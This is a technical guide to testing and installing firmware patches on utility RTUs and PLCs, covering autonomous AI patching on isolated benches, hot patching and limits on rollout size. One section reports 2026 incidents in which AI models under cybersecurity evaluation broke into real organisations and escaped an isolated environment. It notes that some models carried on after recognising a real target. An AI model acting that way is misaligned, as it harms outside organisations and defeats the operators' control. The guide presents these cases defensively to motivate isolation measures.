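| Worst-case cycle time | Quiet load: 21 ms before, 22 ms after. Storm load: 41 ms before; after, the watchdog stopped the RTU three times in an hour | **Fail** |
| Settings and stored data | All 80 settings files loaded in turn; every value intact after restart | Pass |
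| Binary comparison | Two functions changed, both in the parser; all other differences are moved addresses | Pass |
| Hardware in the loop | 300 single-line faults with ten substations' settings, no events lost; storm test stopped because of the cycle-time failure | Incomplete |
| Vendor's statement | Covers both hardware revisions and the utility's SCADA version | Pass |
| Reversal | 20 returns to 4.2.0 on the bench; settings and commands correct each time | Pass |

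The utility does not authorise version 4.2.1. The failure outweighs the nine passes because all 80 RTUs could restart repeatedly in the same storm. The vendor finds that the new length check runs again on every waiting message whenever another arrives. It changes the code to check each message only once and issues version 4.2.2.

The new version has a different hash, so the utility and the laboratory must repeat every test that ran on the old one. The explanation of the original flaw still applies, and the laboratory can reuse its attack messages and add some that the patching system has not seen. The longest pass under storm load is now 42 milliseconds, the storm test loses no events, and the other items pass again.

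## Letting the AI system act alone on test equipment

The vendor's AI system tried 14 candidate patches for version 4.2.1. Suppose each one took 20 actions, such as compiling the code, loading it onto an RTU and sending the hostile message, and an engineer had to approve every action. If the engineer took 15 minutes on average to notice and answer each request (invented numbers again), the 280 approvals would add 70 hours, or almost nine working days.

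Requiring an engineer to approve each load would also prevent very little harm. The engineer cannot tell from a request whether a candidate patch will hang the RTU, and the quickest way to find out is to load it. On a test target, meaning equipment or a simulation that cannot affect a real process, the worst outcome is an RTU that no longer works, and the crash record helps the AI system write a better patch. The engineer would also read the 200th request less carefully than the first. An autonomous patching system should therefore be free to load, crash and restart a test target as often as it needs to, provided the vendor prevents it from accessing the independent tests.

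Letting the AI system act alone is safe only if the test equipment is cut off from every real process. In 2026, four leading AI companies learned that their models had broken into real organisations from test environments the companies had believed were closed.

### What each kind of target can reveal

| Target | Cost | Can reveal | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated firmware: the device's own code on an ordinary computer | Low per run, but the firmware may be hard to start | Parser crashes, rejected valid messages, memory leaks | Timing overruns, differences between hardware revisions |
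| Virtual controller: a program that runs control logic in place of a PLC | Low | Mistakes in control logic | Faults in the vendor's firmware, many timing faults |
| Digital twin: a model kept matched to the plant | High, and the model needs constant updating | Effects on other systems, such as a broken data link | Whatever the model leaves out |
| Spare device | One device per hardware revision | Failed restarts, lost settings, watchdog trips under simulated load | Effects on the process and neighbouring equipment |
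| Hardware-in-the-loop bench: a real controller connected to a simulated process | High | Wrong or late action during a fault | Faults involving equipment that is not on the bench |

Emulated firmware suits the early attempts because a vendor can run many copies at once, but getting it to start is hard. In *FirmPilot*, Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026) tried to emulate 10,033 firmware images from Linux-based connected devices. An established tool got a working web page from 25% of them, and their own system of several AI agents got one from 52%. Many images failed because the emulator lacked the device's stored settings or used different names for its network connections. Each agent in their system could propose only certain kinds of change, and the system kept a change only if the firmware did better in fixed checks after a restart. Claude Code, used as a general-purpose agent, succeeded on 5% of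 the same images. Automatic feedback from the target apparently helped more here than giving the agents more freedom would have.

Those results come from connected consumer-type devices, and controllers may be harder to emulate. The agents also had to reconstruct missing settings, so an emulator of this kind cannot show whether an RTU's real settings survive a restart. *What Your Firmware Tells You Is Not How You Should Emulate It* (2022) explains a more general weakness, using PLC firmware as an example. Many emulators infer from the firmware how the surrounding chips should behave, and their designers count the emulation as successful if it gives the responses the firmware is written to handle. A real chip may behave differently, so a patch that works on the emulator can still hang on the device.

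A virtual controller normally contains none of the RTU vendor's firmware, so it cannot be used to test the parser patch. It can test changes to control logic, but its timing may be unrealistic. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) examined the code of OpenPLC v3, an open-source virtual controller, and found that the controller keeps time by adding the planned interval after each pass, without ever reading a clock. The control logic therefore runs as if every pass took exactly as long as planned, even when the computer is overloaded.

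Other virtual controllers, by contrast, send messages at less regular intervals than hardware ones. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) measured a variation in message spacing of about 37 microseconds for a hardware PLC and about 280 for a software PLC on general-purpose servers. A quarter of a millisecond hardly matters to an RTU that answers a poll every five seconds, but it could make a test of a fast machine fail for reasons unrelated to the patch.

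A digital twin can show how a patch affects the systems around the device. A twin that included the data link might have given warning of the shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant. But a twin needs data from the plant to keep matching it, and the connection that carries the data could also carry commands. *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this danger by modelling a hospital's office and control networks without connecting the model to a real hospital. Operators can send commands through the twin, but only to emulated equipment.

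A spare RTU runs the real code at its real speed, so it would have exposed the watchdog failure in version 4.2.1 if someone had sent it storm traffic. The utility needs one spare of revision B and one of revision C. It should expect to lose a few spares, because a bad candidate patch can leave a device unable to start and repeated loading wears out flash memory.

### Benches that utilities already use

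A hardware-in-the-loop bench can be fairly small. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes a Siemens PLC controlling a process simulated on a PC. Connection delays affected the simulated process, and so did the PLC's real computing time, as it would in a plant.

The National HVDC Centre in Scotland has a much more expensive set-up. HVDC (high-voltage direct current) links carry power over long distances, and the centre has replicas of the control panels for the link between Caithness, Moray and Shetland. According to the HVDC Centre (2025), a simulator calculates the state of the grid in real time and sends the panels voltages and currents like those they would measure on site. The panels send back the pulses that would switch the real converters. Engineers have used the set-up to test how the converter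 station at Spittal responds to faults on nearby lines. The project that created the facility cost just under £14 million, according to Energy Networks Association's *Multi-Terminal Test Environment (MTTE) for HVDC Systems*.

Testing relays is cheaper and more common. *Hardware-in-the-loop Testing of Overcurrent Protection in a Substation Power System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a project by Virginia Tech and the utility Dominion Energy, recommends such tests before relays go into the field. The relay maker SEL claims in *Protection Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing* that its laboratory can run more than 1,000 fault cases in under 24 hours. SEL sells the service, but the speed is plausible for an automated bench. Step-by-step approval makes little sense at that speed, because an engineer would have to answer a request about every 86 seconds, day and night.

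None of these accounts describes an AI system running a test bench alone. The benches were built for human engineers, and some may have a maintenance connection to the utility's network that has never mattered because the engineers knew not to use it.

### UPGRADE and the model hospital

Through its UPGRADE programme (Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense), the US health research agency ARPA-H wants to do for hospitals roughly what the utility in the invented case wants to do for its RTUs. Software would find a flaw, obtain or write a patch, test it on a model of the hospital and then install it with as little interruption as possible. Like the utility, hospitals have equipment from many vendors that they can rarely switch off, and ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* estimates that health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale.

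ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams, which will share up to $43 million if they meet their milestones. Trail of Bits, which also competed in the DARPA contest, is building an AI-driven system that creates and checks several fixes for each flaw. Northeastern University is working on digital twins of a whole hospital's devices. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project* (2026) describes a platform that will generate emulators of medical devices and check fixes in an emulated hospital.

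There are few results so far. Georgia Tech's project began its first phase in September 2025 with $4.9 million. GTRI's *Protecting Patients* (2026) reports that by August its researchers were testing infusion pumps and still developing a network testbed. Galois, another team, held a joint hackathon that it called an "early look" at how the technologies fit together. Neither reports how many patches the teams have tested or how many bad ones the models caught.

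Brendan Saltaformaggio, who leads the Georgia Tech project, says in TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses* that a laboratory cannot recreate a hospital's diversity of devices, data and connections. A utility with 80 RTUs of one model can recreate its setup more easily, although the equipment around the RTUs will vary from one substation to the next.

### How closed tests reached real organisations

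Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of a test environment that was not closed. In the exercises, Anthropic had its models try to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environment. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

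Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Three organisations were affected:

- In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- In another run, a model published harmful software on a public site for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose other systems the model then entered.
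- In the sixth run, a model that could not reach its target searched about 9,000 outside systems for an alternative and broke into one of them.

The earliest incidents happened in April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. Two of the organisations detected nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had connected a Meta model to the internet during a test. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's online service. Irregular said that the cause was the same as in Anthropic's case and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. OpenAI had reported the same kind of breach the day before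 Meta did.

Google's case became public only in September. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which draws on the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, using login details it had guessed or found online. Heather Adkins, a Google security vice-president, said the model had treated the sites as part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Google had made sure the companies were told but saw no need for a public announcement, because the model had done no damage. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular says it told all four AI companies in late July that they were dealing with one issue.

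Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were doing what they had been asked and had false information about where they were. The company has an interest in that reading, but the facts it published mostly support it. Those facts also show that a model's own judgement is a poor safeguard. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it wasn't. Only an internal research model stopped, and by then it had already broken in. Stopping late would be worse at a substation, where a single hostile message can crash a live RTU.

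A mix-up like the one over the company name could easily happen on a utility's bench. The 80 settings files that engineers load into the spare RTU contain the live RTUs' network addresses. If someone has left the bench connected to the control network, a message meant for the spare could reach the real RTU with the same address and crash it. The AI system would probably then go on to the next variant, because a crash is the result it expects from an unpatched RTU.

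In another incident that July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an environment that really was isolated, and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So a correctly configured software barrier can fail too, at least against a model that is good at finding flaws, as an autonomous patching system has to be.

### Establishing that a target is a test target

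The utility should complete the following steps before it gives the AI system access to the bench.

1. List every connection. The list should include network cables, radio links, modems, serial lines, time signals and the wires attached to the output contacts. An RTU with no network connection is still a production system if one of those wires leads to a real breaker.
2. Separate the target physically. Unplugging a cable is better than adding a firewall rule, because a model cannot exploit a flaw in a cable that is not there. If the bench needs live data from the plant, a data diode can supply it. This is a link with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the bench's end, so nothing can travel back.
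3. Use separate credentials. No password, key or account on the bench should work on live equipment. Engineers must therefore replace the passwords in the 80 settings files before loading them. The vendor should sign candidate firmware with a test key that live RTUs reject, so that a stray copy of candidate 7 cannot run in a substation.
4. Check that there is no route to live addresses. Trying to contact a live RTU would be a dangerous way to do this. Instead, an engineer can put a listening computer on each live network, use an authorised laptop to confirm that it picks up messages, and then try to reach it from the bench.
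5. Have someone else check. This person should be neither the AI system nor whoever built the bench. In the Irregular cases, four companies relied on one supplier's environment, and one mistake affected all of them.
6. Treat anything unidentified as production. If a new device appears on the bench network, or the expected target stops answering and the AI system finds another, the work stops until a person has identified the device.

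The physical separation in step 2 is difficult in practice because the most capable models run in their makers' data centres, so a bench that uses one needs an outside connection. The utility could run a smaller model on its own computers, but that model may write worse patches. Otherwise, it can put a gateway between the bench and the internet that passes traffic only to the model's service. The gateway is a software barrier that a capable model might get past, so the utility should make sure that the gateway has no path to its control network either. A breakout could still harm outsiders, as the 2026 incidents did, but it could not open a breaker.

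A check also goes out of date when somebody plugs in a cable or changes a setting, so the checker should repeat the relevant steps after every change. Anthropic lists three things that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. On a bench, a separate device can record all outgoing traffic and cut the connection as soon as a message goes to an address not on the approved list. Anthropic also thinks its models might have stayed inside the exercise if the instructions had clearly specified which systems were in scope. The utility should write clear instructions but set up the bench as if the model will ignore them.

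### Standby controllers, plants in shutdown and spares

A standby controller is a production system. It may do nothing for months, but if the main unit fails, it can take over within moments, running whatever firmware the AI system last loaded. The plant also has no backup while the standby is restarting. The 51-minute outage that NERC reported in 2017 began during a software test at a backup control centre.

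A plant shutdown is a bad time to let an AI system try out multiple patches on its own. Pumps that cool or lubricate the machinery may still be running, and maintenance workers may be inside equipment that a controller could start. Engineers could disconnect the outputs and lock off the power to the machines, but any setting that the AI system had changed would remain when the plant restarted. A shutdown is, however, a good time for people to install a finished patch under the sign-off rules for production systems.

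The same caution applies to a new substation that carries no power yet but already communicates with the control centre, because a malformed reply from its RTU could crash the live control server. A training simulator that shares servers with the control room is a production system, and so is a digital twin that can send commands to the plant.

A spare RTU plugged into a live substation network controls nothing, but it counts as production too because it can send messages to every device on that network. It becomes a test target once engineers have unplugged it, moved it to the bench and gone through the six steps. Before it returns to the storeroom, someone should reload the authorised firmware, check the hash and restore the standard settings, because a crew may use it to replace a failed RTU in an emergency.

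## Ways of putting a patch into a running controller

Firmware 4.2.2 has passed its bench tests, and the invented utility now has to install it on 80 RTUs that are in use. An owner can restart a controller in a maintenance window, patch the standby of a redundant pair and switch over to it, edit the control logic while it runs, or hot-patch the device, which means changing code in its memory without stopping the device.

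Only a restart or a hot patch could fix these RTUs. Each substation has a single RTU, so there is no standby. The parser is part of the firmware, which a logic edit cannot change. Other owners will have more options, as will this utility when it patches its control servers.

### Restarting in a maintenance window

For one RTU, the procedure might go like this:

1. The control-room operator confirms that the grid can spare the RTU and that nobody has planned any switching at that substation.
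2. The crew saves the RTU's settings and event records, and checks the new firmware's hash against the evidence file.
3. The operator stops sending commands to the substation. Someone on site stands by to phone in readings and operate breakers by hand.
4. The crew loads the firmware and restarts the RTU. The substation disappears from the operator's screen for 90 seconds.
5. The crew reads back the settings and compares a few measurements with instruments on site. The operator sends a test command to a spare output, then resumes normal control.

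Restarting an RTU only interrupts monitoring and remote control, but stopping a PLC that runs a process can disrupt the process itself. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Save the Bruised Striver*, deliberately crashed a PLC on a test-bed gas pipeline that used an air compressor. A valve on the low-pressure line closed automatically, and about 30 seconds later the flow in the high-pressure line began to fall quickly. The SCADA server kept recording the last inlet pressure it had received, 204.828 kPa. A planned restart of that PLC could have the same effects unless the crew first fixed the valve in position and the operators knew to ignore the reading.

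The main danger is that the device fails to restart. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional updates to car controllers erase the old firmware before writing the new one, so a power cut between the two steps can leave the unit unusable. An RTU that updates in the same way needs a reliable power supply throughout. To reverse the patch, the crew reloads the old firmware and restarts the RTU again, which works only if it can still accept a file.

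The big advantage of a restart over the other methods is that the device starts from a known state, running exactly the firmware that the engineers tested. They have also already rehearsed the procedure in bench tests.

### Switching to a patched standby

In a redundant pair of controllers, the primary drives the outputs while the standby waits. An owner can patch the pair as follows:

1. Check that the standby is healthy and separate it from the primary. The process keeps running, but without a backup.
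2. Install the new firmware on the standby, restart it and check its settings.
3. Reconnect the two units and copy the primary's current state to the standby.
4. Transfer control of the outputs at the end of a cycle.
5. Watch the patched unit for several days before patching the other one.

If switching to the patched standby controller works, the process loses a few cycles at most. But a clean restart of the standby proves little about the patch, because the standby's outputs do not control the process until the switch.

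The difficult part is transferring the state. A controller's state is everything it stores from one cycle to the next, including timers, counters and active alarms. Suppose a controller holds a valve 60% open to keep a tank at the right level. It calculates the valve position by adding a term for the present error to a running total of past errors. When the level is right, the present error is zero and all 60% comes from the running total. A standby that took over with a total of zero would close the valve, even with correct code and accurate measurements.

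The copied values should all come from the same cycle so that they are consistent with each other. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier design for updating parts of a controller's software without disruption, and notes that its main limitation is having to fit the transfer into one cycle. Suppose a normal pass takes 20 milliseconds and the watchdog's limit is 50. Sending 200 kilobytes over a 100-megabit link takes 16 milliseconds, which fits. Over a 10-megabit link it takes 160 milliseconds, and the watchdog would stop the controller. A designer can copy most of the state in advance and send only the latest changes at the switch, but the software must then track every value that changes after the first copy.

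Between steps 3 and 5, the two units run different firmware and may interpret the same data differently. If the old version counts a timer in milliseconds and the new one in hundredths of a second, a stored value of 5,000 changes from 5 seconds to 50. The two versions may also react differently to the same input. If a patched parser wrongly rejects a 256-byte command that the old one accepts, one unit acts on the command and the other does not. The units then hold different data about the state of the plant, and the outputs may jump when control next switches between them.

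Some redundant systems do not synchronise units with different firmware. This prevents state from being copied incorrectly, but the new unit then has to start without the old one's state. Before choosing this method, an owner should ask the vendor whether it has tested synchronising these two versions in both directions, because switching back means copying state from the new version to the old one.

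Switching back is quick as long as the original primary still has its old firmware. That option was no longer available to the utility whose weekly update stopped generation control at both its control centres.

### Editing control logic online

Many PLCs accept changes to their control logic without stopping. In Rockwell's programming software for its Logix controllers, an engineer typically changes a rung, one line of the diagram that makes up the program, in this order:

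1. The engineer edits a copy of the rung. The controller goes on running the original.
2. The engineer accepts the edit, which sends the new rung to the controller. The controller now holds both versions and still runs the old one.
3. The "test" command makes the controller run the new version and keep the old one in reserve.
4. If something goes wrong, "untest" returns to the old version.
5. If all is well, "assemble" deletes the old version and makes the change permanent.

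Until the engineer assembles the edit, one command, "untest", brings back the old logic. But it only changes which logic runs. If the new rung has latched a pump on, the pump may keep running after the old rung returns, and somebody has to stop it.

The new logic also starts in the middle of a live process. Suppose a new rung is meant to start a pump when a signal changes from off to on. The rung has no record of the previous cycle, so if the signal has been on for hours, the rung may register a change and start the pump at once. Engineers should check the initial value of every stored bit before they press "test".

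Siemens' Configuration in Run lets engineers change the hardware configuration of some controllers while the plant operates, for example by adding an input module. The controller pauses its program briefly to adopt the new configuration, so the owner has to know whether the process can tolerate the pause.

At least 80 makers of industrial devices use the Codesys programming system. In *ICSPatch*, Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos (2023) report that any change to the code makes Codesys recompile the control program and download it again, which they consider undesirable during continuous operation.

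An online edit can sometimes keep dangerous input away from a firmware flaw. One of the Rockwell flaws in *Save the Bruised Striver* crashes the PLC when an alarm instruction receives a text with a negative length. An engineer could add a rung that checks the length first, but an attacker could still cause the crash by changing the length between the check and the alarm instruction. Such a check wouldn't help the RTUs in the invented case, because a message reaches their control logic only after the faulty parser has processed it.

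### How a hot patch works

To hot-patch the invented parser, the vendor would first load the length check, a short piece of code, into unused memory. The RTU would not run it yet.

The next step is to wait for a safe moment. If the processor is halfway through the parser when the code changes, the new instructions may use values that the old ones never set. In a PLC, the safe moment is usually the end of the cycle, after the controller has written its outputs and before it reads new inputs. RLPatch, the tool described in *Save the Bruised Striver*, also loads its patches then. It writes a fixed number of words per cycle, so a large patch takes many cycles to load but only a little time in each.

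The tool then redirects execution to the patch. It can do this by replacing the first faulty instruction with a breakpoint, an instruction that makes the processor stop its normal work and run an error handler. The handler looks up the breakpoint's address in a table, runs the patch and returns to the sound code after the flaw. Many processors can also set breakpoints in hardware. A register holds the faulty instruction's address, and the processor compares it with the address of each instruction it is about to run. This leaves the original code untouched, but chips typically have only two to eight such registers.

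Most hot patches sit in RAM, so they are lost when the power goes off. The permanent firmware still contains the flaw, so after a restart the device is vulnerable again, though the utility's records may still list it as patched. Restarting also makes a bad hot patch easy to undo. If the patch trips the watchdog, the device restarts and runs the old code again.

### What researchers have tested

ICSPatch repairs control logic in Codesys programs without the source code. It copies the memory of a spare PLC, simulates the program with an input that triggers the flaw, and traces the harmful value back to where the control program passed it on. It then fills in a ready-made patch, normally a limit on that value. A person has to supply the limit, and Rajput and colleagues leave process engineers to decide whether the patch is correct.

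ICSPatch located the flaw in all 44 programs it was tested on. Its developers wrote 24 of these, covering five kinds of plant, and took the other 20 from an earlier project. This result is less impressive than it looks, because ICSPatch searches for known patterns and most of the programs contained similar memory errors. Its installation method is more persuasive, as it compares the live PLC's memory with the expected contents and stops if they differ. The final redirection took less than half a microsecond.

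Rajput and colleagues also connected a real PLC to a simulated desalination plant. They attacked the PLC in the 100th cycle, which crashed the unpatched controller's software and reduced the flow of fresh water. The patched controller kept the flow steady.

RLPatch works on closed-source firmware. It compares the vulnerable version with a later one from the vendor, extracts the fix and adapts it to the old version, so it can only patch flaws the vendor has already fixed. The researchers went through the release notes for 13 firmware versions and made 67 hot patches. They then attacked three Rockwell PLCs through 20 flaws, and the patches stopped every attack. On the test-bed pipeline, three attacks cut gas delivery by about a third before patching. After a live patch, they had no effect, and the PLC never lost its connection to the SCADA server.

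RLPatch requires someone to build its update handler into the firmware beforehand, while the PLC is out of service, and to connect to a debug port on the circuit board. Zhou and colleagues needed four months to understand the first PLC, but only a day for each of the others. They acknowledge that this reverse engineering voids the warranty and that an exposed debug port gives attackers another way in.

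Earlier work on smaller embedded devices includes *HERA* (Niesler, Surminski and Davi, 2021), which used a debugging unit in certain ARM chips to redirect execution without a reboot. The tests included flaws in medical devices (Niesler, 2020, *Paper Accepted at NDSS*). HERA runs only on chips with that unit, which can hold six patches. *RapidPatch* (2022) addressed a different problem, that vendors have to write patches for many different devices. It puts a small virtual machine on each device so that one patch can run on several kinds of processor, but this uses some extra memory and reduces speed somewhat.

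Several newer tools try to remove these limits. *AutoPatch* (2024) generates hot patches automatically, because writing one by hand for every device is slow and prone to error, but people still have to review the result. *Kintsugi* (Mackensen, Niesler and colleagues, 2025) covers devices that copy their firmware from permanent memory into RAM before running it. *StackPatch* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets engineers write hot patches in C for three processor families. It fixed 102 of 107 known flaws, and in one test it patched a PLC program on a development board without a restart. The five failures all involved official fixes with dozens of separate edits, so the method is much better suited to adding a single length check than to redesigning a parser.

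Patchlings, the 2026 system for car controllers, stores its patches in flash memory, where they survive a restart. It also reserves some time in every task for future patches. Without a patch, the processor spends that time in an idle loop. Adding a patch shortens the loop by the time the patch needs, so the task takes as long as before. In a test, a simulated brake task never missed its 500-microsecond deadline while the researchers patched a less important task. Writing to flash blocked the processor for up to 69 microseconds. Erasing a section first, as a normal update does, would have blocked it for about 5,900 microseconds, nearly twelve times the deadline.

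If a patch persists through restarts, restarting the controller will not remove a faulty one. Patchlings cannot directly withdraw a patch, so the vendor has to replace it with an empty one. Liu and colleagues expect people to develop and test each patch carefully, but suggest that language models could draft candidates for strict checking.

| Tool | Tested on | Time added | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
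| ICSPatch | Wago PLCs | 0.05 to 17.4 µs per cycle | Remote root access (full control of the device), a spare PLC and an input that triggers the flaw |
| RLPatch | Three Rockwell PLCs | 0.7 to 7.3 µs per cycle for one flaw | Debug port and modified firmware |
| StackPatch | Four development boards | Up to 260 clock cycles, about 4 µs on the slowest board, plus the patch's own code | Modified error handler in the firmware |
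| Patchlings | One automotive board | 3.0 to 3.9 µs at each patched location | Hooks built into the firmware's source code |

The added times are tiny compared with most control cycles, so lack of operating experience is now a bigger objection to hot patching than speed. The ICSPatch plant simulation covered about 500 cycles, and the repeat attacks on the pipeline came at ten-minute intervals. None of these tools has a published record of months of operation in a working plant, which is how long a slow memory leak might take to appear. None has safety certification. Bosch researchers helped to write the Patchlings paper, and the design follows the strictest rules for car electronics, but the paper leaves certification to manufacturers. The published work mentions no PLC or RTU vendor that supports any of these tools, so an owner who used one could be left without help if it failed.

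### Choosing a method

| Method | Interruption | Failure to plan for | Way back | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart in a maintenance window | Seconds or minutes, longer if the process must stop | The device does not start again | Reload the old firmware and restart | The process can do without the device for that long |
| Patch the standby and switch over | Usually a few cycles | The new unit takes over with wrong or missing state | Switch back, while the other unit has the old firmware | There is a redundant pair, and the vendor has tested both versions together |
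| Edit control logic online | Usually none | The new logic moves equipment unexpectedly | One command until the engineer deletes the old logic, then a new edit | The fault is in the control logic |
| Hot-patch memory | Microseconds | The device crashes, or a restart removes the patch unnoticed | Remove the redirection, or restart if the patch is in RAM | An attack is likely before the next window, a stop is unacceptable and the vendor supports the method |

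At the invented utility, a restart cuts off remote control of one substation for 90 seconds. If an operator sends that substation one command a day at a random time, the chance that it falls during the restart is about 0.1%. The operator can postpone a routine command, and someone on site can carry out an urgent one.

A hot patch would avoid the 90 seconds, but only if the vendor had already built a hot-patching mechanism into version 4.2.0. Otherwise the utility would have to install new firmware to get the mechanism, which means a restart anyway. The evidence file would not cover the hot patch, because the RTU would be running the old firmware with a diversion in it, which is different code from version 4.2.2, so the utility would have to repeat most of the tests.

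Those tests would need to include storm traffic. StackPatch rejects a patch if it needs more time than the gap between the watchdog's limit and the longest normal cycle. With version 4.2.0, that gap is 9 milliseconds in a storm (50 − 41). Suppose each check takes 7.25 microseconds, as in RLPatch's slowest result for a single flaw, and 50 messages arrive during one pass. Checking each message once would add 0.36 milliseconds. If the hot patch repeated the mistake in version 4.2.1 and rechecked every waiting message at each arrival, it would make 1,275 checks (1 + 2 + … + 50) and add 9.2 milliseconds. That exceeds the gap, so the watchdog would restart the RTU and the patch would be lost.

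Ordinary restarts would also remove the patch. If each RTU restarts unexpectedly once every two years (another invented figure), the utility would have about 40 restarts a year across its 80 substations. After each one, somebody would have to notice that the patch was gone and reinstall it.

The utility should therefore restart the RTUs in their normal maintenance windows and keep the length filter in front of them until then. A hot patch would make sense if attackers had found a way past the filter during an ice storm, when losing even one substation for 90 seconds could be dangerous, and if the vendor had already tested the patch on that RTU model. Even then, the patch would be a temporary fix, and the crew should install version 4.2.2 after the storm.

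## Limiting how much one bad patch can reach

The invented utility has decided to install version 4.2.2 in its normal maintenance windows. All 80 RTUs will run the same firmware, so one mistake in it could stop them all at once. A patch's blast radius is everything that could stop or misbehave if the patch is wrong. The utility should work out this blast radius before the first installation, because it determines how many RTUs may receive the patch at a time.

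### Working out the blast radius

Counting devices is not enough. The transmission owner whose firewall patch broke its data links in 2016 had patched a single firewall at its main control centre, and NERC's *ICCP Communication Failure Due to Firewall Patch Update* (2016) puts the outage at more than 30 minutes. An owner can work out the blast radius like this:

1. List every device that would receive the patch. The list should include standby units and the spares in the storeroom, because a crew may install a spare months later.
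2. Trace what each device controls, feeds or protects. An RTU controls breakers, but it also feeds measurements to the control server, which may pass them to the state estimator, the generation control software and neighbouring utilities. Engineers should follow each signal until it reaches a piece of equipment or a person.
3. Find what the devices share, such as firmware, software libraries, time sources, firewalls and update servers. If the vendor uses the same message parser in a protection relay, a patch to the shared code will eventually reach the relay too.
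4. Assume that all the patched devices fail together in the worst way their hardware allows. For an RTU, that means operating every output and opening every breaker it controls. A relay might trip a healthy line or fail to trip a faulty one. Backups with the same code fail as well.
5. Ask whether the process stays safe, and whether operators can still see it and act on it. If the answer to either is no, the group is too large or the crew has to block some of the outputs.

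NERC's rules help only partly with step 3. They set a threshold for cyber systems shared by several generating units, based on whether the system could affect 1,500 megawatts or more within 15 minutes. But NERC (2016) explains that "shared" means a discrete system that serves several units. Separate devices with identical firmware would presumably not count, even if one bad patch could stop them all. NERC's *CIP-002-7 Technical Rationale* (2021) notes that infrastructure hosting several control systems may carry more risk than any one of them, so the draft standard lists it separately. An owner should also list the update server separately.

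### The N-1 rule

Under the N-1 rule, a grid must stay within its limits after losing any one of the N lines, transformers, generators and other elements in service. *Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (Ten, Yamashita and colleagues, 2018) explains why this takes spare capacity. When a substation drops out, other circuits have to carry its power. If they are already nearly full, they overload, their protection disconnects them, and the power moves on to the next circuits. This cascade can end in a widespread blackout. Some sites need a wider margin. A nuclear plant, for example, may have to withstand two simultaneous losses, according to *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021).

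Restarting an RTU does not use up the N-1 margin, because the lines at that substation keep carrying power. But an RTU that wrongly opened all its breakers would disconnect every line that meets there, so one bad RTU can exceed N-1. A bad patch installed on all 80 RTUs at once could exceed it many times over.

RTUs that merely stop communicating also weaken the grid, though less obviously, by making it harder for operators to recover from a fault. After the grid loses an element, operators have 30 minutes to return it to a secure state, a limit that Ten and colleagues trace to NERC's standards. They do this by adjusting generators and switching lines, partly through RTUs. If 60 RTUs have stopped communicating when a tree brings down a line, the grid should survive that loss, but operators may not be able to prepare it for the next one in time.

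Planners do study some simultaneous losses. An earlier edition of NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* includes the loss of two neighbouring circuits on the same towers. Shared firmware, unlike shared towers, does not appear on a map. It is probably common, since *A Diversity-based Substation Cyber Defense Strategy utilizing Coloring Games* (2018) describes substations as highly alike because they depend on a limited number of vendors. Ten and colleagues argue that planning only for N-1 no longer makes sense when an attacker could trip equipment at several substations almost simultaneously. A bad patch would not pick the most damaging substations, as an attacker might, but it could easily reach a larger number of substations.

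### How a contingency study sets the group size

A contingency study simulates the grid after such losses. The engineer enters the expected demand, generation and planned outages, then removes everything that the RTUs in a proposed group could disconnect. The program calculates the flow on each remaining line and the voltage at each substation. As NERC requires in planning studies, it should also simulate what automatic equipment would do next, such as generators tripping on low voltage. If everything stays within limits, the engineer adds another substation and runs the study again. The largest group that passes is the most the utility may patch at once.

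Losing part of a group can be worse than losing all of it. Suppose one substation connects a power station and another supplies a city. Losing both leaves supply and demand roughly in balance, while losing only the power station causes a shortage. The study should therefore cover every combination of substations within the group. A group of 4 has 15 combinations and a group of 15 has 32,767, which a computer can work through. The utility should not study every possible group, because there are about 1.6 million ways to choose 4 substations out of 80, and 6.6 quadrillion ways to choose 15.

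Sou and Sandberg (2023), in *Resilient Scheduling of Control Software Updates in Radial Power Distribution Systems*, turned the same idea into a method for scheduling updates to smart inverters, which connect solar panels and similar sources to local networks. They assume that an inverter whose update fails may feed in any amount of power its hardware allows, so each update uses up part of the network's voltage and current margins. Their program sorts the updates by the size of this effect, largest first, and puts each one into the fullest time slot that still has room for it, or into a new slot if none has room.

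The program fitted 10,476 updates into four slots in less than three seconds. The same network needed two slots under more typical conditions, while a network with 94 nodes needed eleven. The safe group size evidently depends much more on the network's spare margin than on the number of devices.

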